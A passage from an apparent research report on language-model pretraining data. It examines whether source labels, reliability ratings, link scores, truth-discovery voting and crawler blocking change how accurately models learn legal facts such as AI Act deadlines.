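A filter lowers the share of wrong pages only if it keeps a smaller proportion of them than of correct pages. In Gururangan and colleagues' test, articles from unreliable and reliable outlets passed at nearly the same rate. If wrong and correct pages about this law passed at similarly close rates, at most two percentage points apart, a 5% share of wrong pages would end up between about 4% and 6%.

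The most realistic row probably varies from law to law. Spam sites and hasty posts contain many invented rules, and a quality classifier should remove many of them. But after a law changes, most of the errors may be outdated statements in well-written memos. To find out, researchers would need to check a sample of pages about one law against the official record and compare the quality scores of the correct and incorrect pages.

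## Does it help to tell the model where each document came from?

Instead of removing doubtful documents, developers can put information about each document's source, such as its web address, in front of the text during pretraining. This technique is called metadata conditioning. In some experiments it modestly raises scores on general benchmarks, and experiments with artificial data suggest that a model can learn to take more from a source that has proved reliable. It's much less clear that labels make a model more accurate about law, because a source can only prove reliable in training by agreeing with other text, which may itself be wrong.

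### What goes in front of the text

The template in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) is "URL:", the website's domain name, a blank line and then the document. A copy of the AI Act from the EU's legal database would begin "URL: eur-lex.europa.eu", and a law firm's memo about the Act would begin with the firm's domain instead. Adding this line takes almost no work, since Common Crawl already records the address of each page.

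The model reads the label but doesn't have to predict it. For each document,

loss = −Σ log P(token | label, earlier tokens),

where the sum covers only the document's own tokens. Gao and colleagues left the label out of the loss because including it slightly lowered their scores. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Step 3.5 Flash*, made a different choice for a released model with 196 billion parameters. Their labels give each text's content type, language, domain and source. They included the labels in the loss for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then stopped, on the assumption that the model had learned to use them by then. They give faster and more efficient training as the reason for using labels, not accuracy.

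Users don't normally begin a question with a web address, so a model also needs training on documents without source labels. Gao and colleagues compared four ways of training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens.

| Training documents | Average score on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.7 |
| Labels throughout | 50.3 |
| 90% labelled and 10% unlabelled, mixed together | 56.4 |
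| Labels for the first 90% of training, none for the last 10% | 56.7 |

All four models were tested without source labels. The model trained with labels throughout did much worse than one trained without them, but a short final phase of training on ordinary text more than made up the difference.

### Sorting sources or trusting them

Suppose 100 documents give the start date of the AI Act's duties for recruitment software. Twenty are official pages that give the current date, in December 2027. The other 80 are law-firm memos, of which 20 give the current date and 60 give the old one, in August 2026. Without source labels, a model that reproduces the proportions in its data gives "December" a probability of 0.4, and its average loss on that word is 0.67. With labels, it can learn to give "December" a probability of 1 on official pages and 0.25 in memos, which lowers the average loss to 0.45.

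The labels have made the model better at predicting its training text, but not necessarily at answering questions. A user who asks about the deadline without naming a source gets a blend of the two:

P(December) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

That is the same answer as before, and a final phase of unlabelled text with the same mix of sources would push the model towards it anyway. Sorting documents by source therefore helps on its own only if the question comes with a label. Unlabelled questions benefit only if labelling the documents also changes how much the model learns from each source.

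That second effect is the main hope for metadata conditioning. If statements from one domain often help to predict text elsewhere, the model might absorb more from that domain. Gao and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results, but they don't know whether it is right or whether labels only help the model organise what it learns, without helping it tell good sources from bad.

### Useful facts among junk

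*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gave an early reason to expect a large benefit. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they could estimate how many bits of information about those people each model had stored. In one experiment, an eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest came from junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people so large that most of them never appeared.

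The junk reduced the amount of useful information that models stored by up to 20-fold, compared with training on the useful biographies alone. When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography, the reduction was only 2-fold. When they showed each useful fact 300 times instead of 100, the junk reduced storage 3-fold without the token and not at all with it.

Allen-Zhu and Li did not tell the model what the marker meant. Presumably, the model learned to memorise the text that followed it because those facts came up again. They conclude that models can identify knowledge-rich sources on their own, and propose putting domain names in front of all web pages. However, they did not test real domain names, and a marker that appears only on useful text is a much more reliable signal than a domain that hosts both good and bad pages.

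The junk also wasn't false. It distracted from the useful biographies but didn't contradict them. The researchers' real-world example of junk is the serial number of a random product. When they replaced the junk with biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times, it did no harm even without a marker. This doesn't show that repeated errors are harmless, because those biographies were about other people, whereas fifty memos with an old deadline contradict the regulation that changed it.

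For law, the experiment is most relevant to obscure rules. A county's early-voting hours might appear on only a few pages, and a model could fail to store them among so much other text. Markers on local government pages might then make the model guess less. The experiment gives little reason to expect markers to correct an outdated statement.

### A source with a track record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing whether models trust some sources more than others. They fine-tuned existing models, mainly one with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

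In the first stage, the model was trained on statements linking made-up aliases to famous people, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Statements with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers. For example, one linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, and the answers described xyz as a queen. Statements with the unreliable tag never agreed with the answers. One linked "abc" to Socrates, but according to the answers abc had lived in the UK.

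In the second stage, the model saw statements about new aliases, with no questions or answers to show whether they were right. For example, a statement with the reliable tag linked "bgn" to Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag linked "qwe" to Curie. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases without the tags. It had learned more from statements with the reliable tag than from those with the unreliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions of the experiment.

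This is better evidence of trust than Allen-Zhu and Li's result, because the tag from the first stage changed what the model learned in the second stage, and the questions had no tag. In Li and colleagues' experiment with invented newspapers, described earlier, a preference for a source also carried over to new people.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the model's gradients. After the first stage, the gradients of new statements with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with the gradients of the questions about them. The influence formula above implies that a training step on such a statement should improve the answers more. The researchers are not sure what causes the alignment.

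The effect first became noticeable in models with one billion parameters, and it appeared only when the famous person's name came last in the statement, as in "xyz is Cleopatra". A regulation that amends another by replacing numbered points is worded very differently, so the effect may not carry over to legal text.

The researchers also tried a new tag in the second stage. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with the new tag than on those with the reliable one. They can't explain this. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag rather than to trust the reliable one. When they trained the model on both stages together, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

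Another variation, which used imperfect tags, is more worrying for law. Statements with the reliable tag were right 95% of the time, and those with the unreliable tag were wrong 95% of the time. The model learned more from the false statements with the reliable tag than from the true statements with the unreliable tag. By analogy, a model might absorb an outdated page from a respected institution more readily than a correct post from a poor source. Few legal forums are wrong 95% of the time, so real sources differ less than the two tags did, and the effect would probably be weaker.

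### Web addresses in ordinary pretraining

Gao and colleagues tested source labels on real web pages. Their model trained on 160 billion tokens with labels had an average score of 56.7, which matched that of a model trained on 240 billion tokens without them. They also found gains with models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with two other web datasets.

One of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. The labelled model scored 38.5 on it, compared with 35.2 for the unlabelled one. This is the result most relevant to copied errors, but it isn't strong evidence that the model had learned which sources to trust. The unlabelled model scored 37.8 after training on more data, and so did another model trained on more strictly filtered data. Each figure comes from a single training run.

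Another test makes it even less likely that the overall gain comes from trust in familiar names. The researchers replaced every domain name with a random string, so pages from one website still shared a label, but the label had no meaning. The average score was again 56.7, so grouping the documents by website was enough to produce the gain. A model could still learn that a particular random string marks a good source, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model did, but it couldn't rely on recognising a name such as Wikipedia.

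Later results were more mixed. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of web pages selected for educational value. A model trained on pages labelled with their full web addresses reached the same benchmark average after 60 billion tokens as a model trained without labels reached after 100 billion. But they could not reproduce the gain Gao and colleagues found from labelling pages for the first 90% of training and leaving the rest unlabelled, possibly because the data and tests differed.

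The gain also depended on the prompt. When each test question came with five worked examples, the model trained with web addresses averaged 47.8, compared with 46.7 for the model trained without them. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. The researchers suggest that a longer prompt gives the model more information about the kind of document it is processing. If so, someone who types a one-line question about a filing deadline may get little benefit.

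Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, extended the comparison to other labels.

| Label in front of each document | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Educational quality, three levels | 46.6 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| The same five empty tokens on every document | 47.1 |
| Domain name only | 47.2 |
| Educational quality, two-digit score | 47.3 |
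| Free-form topic and format written by a language model | 47.3 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |

Only detailed labels helped, so labelling documents simply as "official" or "unofficial" might do little, though nobody seems to have tried it. Combining the web address with the two-digit quality score sped up early training but gave no lasting advantage. Training the model to predict labels placed after the text also helped, though usually less.

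Meaningless tokens that were identical on every document, and so conveyed nothing about its source, still produced 0.4 of the 1.0 point gained from full web addresses. Part of the benefit evidently doesn't require provenance. The full address also often contains words from the page's title. The researchers found that copying these words makes the text easier to predict, which lowers the training loss without necessarily improving what the model knows. They conclude that they still don't clearly understand why labels work.

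### The census question

These benchmarks mostly test science, common sense and general knowledge. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) comes closest to testing governance facts. It studies questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which department publishes the census. The answer is the Department of Census and Statistics in Sri Lanka and the Office of the Registrar General & Census Commissioner in India. A model that has learned both names may still give the one for the wrong country.

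The researchers trained models from scratch on English-language news. For some models, they put each article's web address, country and continent before the text, and for others they used only the article. The test had 18,700 questions about 17 countries, on subjects including politics, government and civic institutions. Of these, 1,700 didn't name the country and came in two versions that differed only in the country named in the surrounding prompt. A model passed one of these questions if it favoured the named country's answer over the other country's in both versions.

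| Model size | Pairs passed, trained without labels | Pairs passed, trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

In both columns, the test prompts gave the country, so training with labels improved the models' use of that information, but only by about 30 pairs out of 1,700 for the smaller model and 47 for the larger. The larger model could apparently achieve most of its successes just by using the country in the prompt, and it still failed three-quarters of the pairs.

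No model could pass when the prompt didn't name the country, because the two versions of a question were identical. This matters for the vaccine questions that Waight and colleagues asked in each country's main language. Training labels might help a model use the words "in Germany" in a prompt, but they can't reveal where a user lives.

When the question itself named the country, models with labels in both training and testing were more accurate than models without them in either, by 0.9 percentage points at the smaller size and 2.1 at the larger. Some of this small gain may come from the prompt, because Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison changes the prompt as well as the training.

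The web address carried most of the useful information, and adding the country and continent changed little. About 43% of the addresses contained a country code, such as ".uk". But labels couldn't replace missing text. When the researchers left one continent out of the training data, models predicted news from that continent less well, with or without labels. A label for a small country's official gazette wouldn't help either if the crawler had never saved the gazette.

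Mukherjee and colleagues did not include a final training phase without labels. In a check with a different model design, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On labelled news, the model trained with labels scored 9.33 and the model trained without them scored 9.85. On unlabelled news, the label-trained model did worse, scoring 10.45 against 9.97. A developer who skipped the final phase could therefore make a model worse at handling prompts without labels, which are the kind most users write.

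*MAPLE* tests whether a model can match an answer to a place, not whether it can choose between two sources that disagree about the same place. The prompts used invented web addresses, such as globalfactcheck.org followed by a country code, so a model couldn't draw on any real publisher's record.

### When most sources are out of date

Krasheninnikov and colleagues decided which statements were true by making them fit the questions and answers. In pretraining, the only check on a statement is other text. A source becomes useful for prediction when other documents agree with it, but they may agree because they copied the same mistake. The researchers warn that common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way, through what they call "consistent-seeming support".

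In the recruitment deadline example, 60 of 100 documents had the old date. A memo with that date matches 59 of the other 99 documents, while an official page with the current date matches only 39. On the deadline alone, the outdated memo therefore predicts the rest of the training data better than the official page does, and a model that learned to rely on whatever predicts other text would learn to rely on the memo.

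But each source discusses many points. If an official site and the commentary agree about thousands of older laws, a model might learn that the site is generally reliable and apply that to a recent amendment. The best argument for using labels with law is that an official page could then outweigh a larger number of memos, much as the reliable tag sometimes outweighed the evidence from the questions and answers.

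But a good law firm can build up the same record. Its memos were right about thousands of older laws too, and a label with the firm's name doesn't show which memos have since gone out of date. Official domains have the same problem. EUR-Lex hosts both the 2024 version of Article 113 and the 2026 amendment, and both get the label "eur-lex.europa.eu", so only a date label could separate them. Source labels are more promising against publishers that are often wrong, such as sites full of unchecked AI-written text, than against outdated statements from careful publishers.

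Despite its authority, official text may also be less useful than commentary for predicting other documents, because a statute's wording differs from that of the news stories, memos and questions that discuss it. If a model learns to rely on sources that help it predict this more ordinary text, it could come to rely more on clear commentary than on the law itself. No one seems to have tested this, but researchers could do so by repeating Krasheninnikov and colleagues' two stages with statutes and memos instead of invented tags.

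### Lost and false origins

A web address records where the crawler found a page, but the text may have been reposted from somewhere else. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state-coordinated media were on known government or news domains. Domain labels would have attributed many of the others to companies and fiction sites, so the labels would not have helped a model discount those copies, even if it had learned to discount state media.

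Labeling a document with the site that hosts it can also mislead when the text is accurate. When activeMind.legal reproduces Article 113 word for word, the label attributes the statute to a business that sells legal advice. The European Parliament's timeline has the opposite problem, because it is commentary but its label names an official domain. A curator could label the original publisher instead, but would first have to identify it, which is easy for an exact copy of a statute and much harder for a paraphrase of an unnamed memo.

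In Gao and colleagues' data, 2% of domains supplied about 65% of the text. Labelling only those domains and marking all others "unknown" helped less than labelling everything, so the labels on the many small sites evidently helped too. A county election office's website is probably one of these small sites. The training data contains few pages from each one, which gives a model little evidence of whether the site is reliable.

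False origins are a more deliberate risk. Gao and colleagues found that a label could steer their model even if the website didn't exist. In one test, they used invented addresses suited to each benchmark, such as factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions. This raised the average score of the model trained with labels from 56.7 to 57.2 but barely affected the model trained without them. Real addresses also affected scores. On common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts.

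The results for invented addresses suggest that an unfamiliar site's name may affect how a model treats its content. This could help a new government website, but also an impostor, since anyone can register a domain that sounds official, such as myvotega.com, the private site behind ChatGPT's error. Gao and colleagues tested addresses in prompts, so their result doesn't prove that a model would learn more from an official-sounding site during training. It does mean that a curator shouldn't rely on a model to distinguish a real election office from an imitation by its address.

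Developers can prevent the simplest forgeries by taking each document's URL from the crawler's record rather than from the page. Otherwise, a blog could print "URL: eur-lex.europa.eu" at the top of a post. This wouldn't help with lookalike domains or with false text that someone posts on a genuine site.

### Naming a source in the answer

Chatbots that search the web could use provenance when they answer, even if they had no labels in training, but evidence on how well they do so is mixed. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026), which studied labels on retrieved text, found that models ignored source names as a sign of reliability even when the prompt told them to consider the names. It proposes that ordinary training never required models to predict whether a source was reliable, so they don't use a name such as ESPN to judge whether to trust the text. Other tests, including *Is Sycophancy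 a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models followed claims more often when a seemingly credible source made them. The results may differ because models can use a description of a source as credible more easily than a bare name.

If the proposed explanation is right, changing the prompt won't be enough, and developers will need to train models to judge sources. Metadata conditioning might help by making a source's record useful for prediction. But *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* concerns text that a model reads while answering, and a model that judges such text well hasn't necessarily absorbed more from good sources in pretraining.

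A more direct use of provenance is to have a model name the document where it learned a fact, without searching for it. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) introduces a test of this ability. It continues a model's pretraining on documents from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and scientific papers, along with some entirely new ones, and then asks questions that the model must answer with the title of a supporting document. Many Common Crawl pages have missing or poor titles, so the researchers had a language model write new ones. These titles can identify a page within the dataset but not its original publisher.

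Citations would make some errors easier for users to catch. Someone who sees that an answer about the AI Act comes from a March 2025 memo can check whether the law has changed since. But a citation test only measures whether the cited document supports the answer. A model that gives 2 August 2026 as the deadline and correctly cites the memo it learned the date from would pass even if the deadline had since changed.

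## Who decides which sources are reliable, and what bias does that bring?

With source labels, the model has to learn which publishers are reliable. In source reliability weighting, developers decide this before training and give more weight to documents from sources they rate as reliable. Accurate ratings could reduce errors about law, but no published pretraining study seems to have tested this directly. Each way of rating sources also has its own bias. Experts may favour outlets that share their outlook, ratings based on links favour popular sites, and methods that compare claims across sources can favour whatever most sources repeat.

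### From a rating to a training weight

Developers can drop every document from sources rated below a cut-off. They can also repeat documents from good sources, or sample documents at different rates. A page with a rate of 0.5 has an even chance of entering the training data. Each of these choices gives a document a weight, which is the average number of times it appears in the data. With a weight of 2.5, every page appears twice and half of the pages appear a third time.

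In the earlier example of 100 documents about the deadline for recruitment software, all 20 official pages but only 20 of the 80 law-firm memos give the current date. If official pages have weight w and memos have weight 1, then

share giving the current date = (20w + 20) / (20w + 80).

Any weight above 2 puts the current date in the majority. Unlike a label, the weight also affects answers to questions that mention no source. But the calculation assumes every official page is up to date. The last column below shows what happens if half of them reproduce the 2024 text.

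| Weight of official pages | Current date, all official pages up to date | Current date, half of them outdated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% |
| 20 | 88% | 46% |

With half the official pages outdated, no weight can bring the current date above 50%.

Developers also have to choose how much weight to give each type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which ranks health documents for a search system, multiplies each document's relevance by 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.35 for unknown sources. The paper describes these weights as assumptions, not measurements of accuracy. The weights apply to documents that a model reads when it answers, so the paper can't show what they would do in pretraining.

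### Ratings by experts and volunteers

Media Bias/Fact Check is an independent organisation that rates news sites for political bias and for factual reporting, on a scale from "Very Low" to "Very High". NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists, scores sites out of 100. According to *Navigating the Web of Misinformation* (2023), a site that scores below 60 fails NewsGuard's basic standards of credibility and transparency. A site can lose points for hiding who owns it even if every date it publishes is right, so the score isn't an error rate.

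Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have often debated, with verdicts such as "generally reliable" and "deprecated". Anyone can read the arguments behind a verdict. But the editors are choosing sources for an encyclopedia, and they have little reason to debate one that nobody tries to cite. Both the expert ratings and Wikipedia's list mainly cover news and other well-known sites, so many law firms and local government offices probably have no rating.

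Users of a rating also have to choose a cut-off, which can matter as much as the rating. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023) counted sites as reliable if Media Bias/Fact Check rated them "Mostly Factual" or higher, and included that level because CNN and The Washington Post were in it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) required at least "High". A developer who applied this stricter rule to the ratings used in the earlier paper would have dropped both outlets.

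Combining lists creates further problems. *CRED-1* (2026) merges two lists of unreliable sites, one with 825 domains and the other with 2,040. Only 193 domains appear in both, but the raters may have looked at different sites rather than disagreed about the same ones. When the lists' categories for a site conflict, *CRED-1* keeps the less favourable one, so a single rater's mistake can lower the site's rating. *Mutual Hyperlinking Among Misinformation Peddlers* (2021) combined four lists and had to remove about a dozen sites by hand, including the satirical newspaper The Onion and the news site HuffPost.

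### Are the ratings politically slanted?

Some politicians and publishers on the American right accuse NewsGuard of marking down conservative outlets for their views. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same published, apolitical criteria to every site. Unequal average scores wouldn't settle the dispute, because outlets on one side might publish more false statements. Published criteria wouldn't settle it either, because raters still choose which articles to check and judge how serious each mistake is.

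Some lists mix political position with accuracy. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues counted a site as reputable only if it was labelled pro-science, least biased, left-centre or right-centre. This excluded any outlet labelled simply "Left" or "Right", however accurate its reporting. One of the lists in *CRED-1* has a category for "bias" alongside those for fake news and conspiracy theories. A developer who drops every site on such a list removes some viewpoints along with the false statements.

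Agreement between raters is weaker evidence when their lists share an origin, as many do. *CRED-1*'s larger list consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated low. Its other list, OpenSources, grew out of work by the media scholar Melissa Zimdars. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* checked its selection from Media Bias/Fact Check against six other collections, including the list drawn from Media Bias/Fact Check's own ratings, OpenSources and a list by Zimdars. Agreement among these lists is therefore partly the result of copying.

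Even accurate ratings can change the political mix of the training data. Suppose two parties each have 100 outlets that lean towards them, all the outlets publish the same amount, and fair raters fail 10 on one side and 30 on the other. Dropping the 40 failed outlets would remove false statements, but the split in the remaining text would go from even to 56% and 44%. Developers could restore the balance by giving the smaller group a weight of about 1.3, but they should make that decision about viewpoints separately from the decision about accuracy.

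To test the charge that source ratings are politically slanted, researchers could collect statements about deadlines, votes and legal duties from outlets across the political spectrum, hide the publishers' names, and check each statement against the official record. If outlets with similar error rates had different ratings depending on their politics, that would be strong evidence of bias in how the ratings treat legal reporting.

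### Ratings from links

Search engines have long used links as a sign of quality. PageRank, the measure behind Google's original search engine, gives a page a high score if many pages link to it, especially pages that themselves have high scores. Nobody has to judge the content, so a rater's political opinions don't affect the score, but it measures popularity rather than accuracy.

In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) used links between websites to choose pretraining data. They scored 13.9 million sites in Common Crawl and trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Choosing pages by scores similar to PageRank worked no better than choosing them at random, as DCLM's developers had found earlier. Betweenness, which counts how often a site lies on the shortest chain of links between two other sites, was more useful. Facebook, Google and YouTube had the highest betweenness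 scores.

Choosing pages from central sites improved results on symbolic reasoning, while choosing pages from sites at the edge of the web improved results on science and factual knowledge. An equal mix of the two averaged 41.4% on 23 tests, compared with 39.8% for random selection. The tests didn't measure knowledge of current law, but the result is a reason not to use links as a sign of reliability. A county election office is probably near the edge of the web, and a rule that favoured central sites would give it less weight.

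### Judging sources by their claims

Truth discovery estimates which sources are accurate by comparing their claims. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes the circular principle behind it: sources are reliable if they often give true information, and information is probably true if reliable sources give it. An algorithm starts with a guess at each source's reliability, estimates which claims are true, uses those estimates to revise the reliability guesses, and repeats until the results settle.

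Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), gave each source a vote of

ln(nA / (1 − A)),

where A is the source's accuracy, meaning the fraction of its claims that are true, and n is the number of possible false values. They assume that a source gives the true value with probability A and each particular false value with probability (1 − A)/n. Dividing one by the other gives nA/(1 − A), the number of times more likely a source is to give a value if it is true than if it is false. The logarithm lets the algorithm add votes instead of multiplying these ratios.

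Suppose there are 10 possible false dates for a deadline. Two blogs, each with an accuracy of 0.6, give the old date, and one official text with an accuracy of 0.95 gives the current date. Each blog's vote is ln(15) = 2.71, and the official text's is ln(190) = 5.25.

| How the blogs count | Vote for old date | Vote for current date | Probability of current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As two independent sources | 5.42 | 5.25 | 45% |
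| Once, because one copied the other | 2.71 | 5.25 | 89% |

Two mediocre sources can therefore outvote a very good one if they reached the same answer independently. To detect copying, the researchers look for shared mistakes, because accurate sources often agree on true values but independent sources are unlikely to make the same unusual error. The algorithm then reduces a source's vote according to the probability that it copied. In this example, if a copying blog takes 80% of its claims from the other, even a 10% probability of copying would be enough for the official text to win.

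Dong and colleagues tested the method on the author lists that online bookshops gave for computer science books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Author lists that were correct |
|---|---|
| One vote per bookshop | 71% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 79% |
| Equal votes, with copies discounted | 83% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy, with copies discounted | 87% |

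Copy detection contributed more than accuracy weights did. In simulations where most sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy without detecting copies did worse than counting every source equally. A copied source and its copies agree with each other, so the algorithm rates them all as accurate and gives them more weight. A developer who estimated the accuracy of legal websites by how often they agreed could make the same mistake.

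Copy detection works poorly for stale statements. The researchers note that an out-of-date value can be more common than other false values, and that sharing a common false value is weak evidence of copying. Two bloggers may both give the old deadline because each read the 2024 Act. Their blogs are then independent sources, and in the example their deadline would be accepted.

The assumption about false values fails here. The formula treats all ten wrong dates as equally likely, so it counts agreement on one of them as strong evidence. If almost everyone who is wrong gives the same old date, n should be close to 1. With n = 1, each blog's vote is only 0.41 and the official text's is 2.94, so it would take eight independent blogs to outvote the official text. The researchers describe an extension for uneven false values, but to use it, a curator would need to know how errors about a particular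 law are distributed. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) keeps the same basic formula and still limits it to facts that don't change over time.

Giving official text an accuracy of 1 would make its vote infinite, so no number of correct memos could outvote an outdated page on a government website. A good record can also protect a false claim. In one of the 2009 simulations, a source that was right about everything else needed only three copiers to establish one false value against 25 other sources, five of them independent. A respected law firm that missed an amendment could have a similar effect without intending to.

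Newer search systems also have to balance agreement among sources against trust in each source. *MIRAGE* (2026) adds 0.69 to a claim's score for the first independent source that supports it, while moving from the least to the most trusted domain adds at most 0.35. Its developers chose these numbers so that trust in a domain could not override consensus. If a law changed last month, however, the consensus may be wrong because it still reflects the old law.

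### Google's attempt to rate the web

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied truth discovery to the web. They used 2.8 billion statements that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion pages. Each statement had a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". They defined a source's trustworthiness as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct.

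The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the websites did, so the researchers estimated both kinds of error together. If several reliable programs found "USA" on a page and one poor program found "Kenya", the model could attribute the error to the poor program rather than the page. The researchers set n to 10, as in the example above, and found that other settings gave similar results.

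The method scored about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, from each of which it had probably extracted at least five statements correctly. The researchers found almost no relationship between the scores and PageRank across 2,000 sites. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. The researchers also checked 100 sites with very high trust scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5.

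This is the best evidence here that checking claims can find accurate sites that would be missed by relying on links. It doesn't show that training on those sites makes a language model more accurate, since the researchers didn't train one. They also took their facts from a general database and didn't test legal deadlines. A statement such as "AI Act, start date, 2 August 2026" would be difficult to score, because the method allows only one true value per item, while the Act has different dates for different duties. A legal version would have to include the duty, the place and the date of the statement.

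The researchers could check only about a quarter of the statements against Freebase, a large database of facts. Basing the initial estimates of source quality on known facts cut the main model's squared error from 0.105 to 0.054, though part of this gain may come from testing against the same database. They left the problem of detecting copying across billions of pages unsolved, which is a serious gap for legal commentary.

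### One weight for everything on a site

A government can be the best source on what its law says but a poor judge of what the law achieves, because it is assessing its own policy. For example, the European Commission's guide is a good place to look up when the AI Act's duties begin, but a Commission claim that the Act was helping European companies would be less reliable.

Suppose 20 official pages all describe a law as successful and 80 other documents are evenly divided, so 60% of the documents are favourable. If a developer gives the official pages a weight of 5, the favourable share rises to 78%. In the deadline example, the same weight raised the share of correct dates from 40% to 67%. Weighting official sources more heavily can therefore reduce factual errors while pushing the model towards the government's view. Scripted news also pushed a model towards the government's view in Waight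 and colleagues' experiment.

Government websites also publish material that no official has checked. The law professor Janet Freilich gives US examples in GovExec's *Government websites are loaded with misinformation*. Companies report their own pollution figures to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes them unchecked. Almost a quarter of US life-science patents include experiments that nobody carried out. Freilich is mainly concerned with missing checks rather than propaganda, but weighting every government domain highly would increase the influence of this material too.

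Developers could reduce the problem by weighting kinds of pages instead of whole domains. They could give statutes and gazettes a high weight for what the law says, and leave press releases and impact claims at an ordinary weight. This would take more work than listing domains, and someone would have to classify pages that contain both kinds of material.

Other publishers' accuracy also varies by subject. Suppose an outlet gets 98% of its sports facts right but only 60% of its legal facts, and law makes up a tenth of its output. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%. In the vote formula with n = 10, that gives it a vote of 5.09, almost as high as the official text's, while its accuracy on law alone would give it 2.71. Dong and colleagues' Google system could rate a site separately for different properties, such as dates of birth and nationalities, but it combined these ratings when there were too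 few statements, as would often happen with specialised law.

Source weights can also put small jurisdictions at a disadvantage. Suppose ten local pages state a county's unusual voting rule correctly, and five national news articles give the rule that applies elsewhere. If a developer turned the weights from *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* into sampling rates and classified the local pages as unknown, the local pages would count for 3.5 documents and the news articles for 3.75. The wrong rule would have slightly more weight even though twice as many pages gave the right one. Developers shouldn't give an unrated source the same low weight as one that experts have checked and found unreliable.

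### Reputable sites block more crawlers

Publishers also affect the mix of sources by deciding which crawlers may collect their pages. They list these permissions in a file called robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore, though most large AI companies say theirs obey it. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, which they classified using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

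Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing this had been 23% in September 2023. Between 40% and 50% of reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites.

Misinformation sites made up about 17% of the working sites in the study, but they would make up roughly 24% to 28% of the sites Common Crawl could still collect if its crawler obeyed every robots.txt file. These figures count sites rather than pages and cover only the study's selection, so they are not estimates for the whole web. Popularity may explain part of the gap between reputable and misinformation sites in blocking crawlers, since reputable sites in the study were more often among the web's most visited, and large publishers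 have more staff to manage crawlers.

Blocking also makes the available text older. Common Crawl can keep pages it saved before a newspaper blocked its crawler, but it can't add the newspaper's later corrections and reports on amendments. A developer who then gave the newspaper a high weight for its reliability would be giving more weight to its old articles. Developers can license newer articles, but this favours publishers large enough to negotiate. The study covered news sites, so it doesn't show whether law firms and government offices block crawlers at similar rates.

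### Which sources models already prefer

Developers could ask a language model to rate sources for them. Models do consistently prefer some sources to others, at least when they read documents in a prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about fictional people, places and organisations. They measured how much attributing the tables to invented sources changed a model's choice.

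The models generally preferred government sources, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, so they treated popularity as a sign of credibility.

When the researchers showed the same social media user's table twice, the ranking reversed and every model preferred it to the government's. When two users supported a claim but their table appeared only once, the models still preferred the government's. The models evidently responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but often not enough to restore the original order.

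The experiment concerned documents in the prompt, not training data, where Slocum and colleagues found that a source's apparent credibility made little difference.

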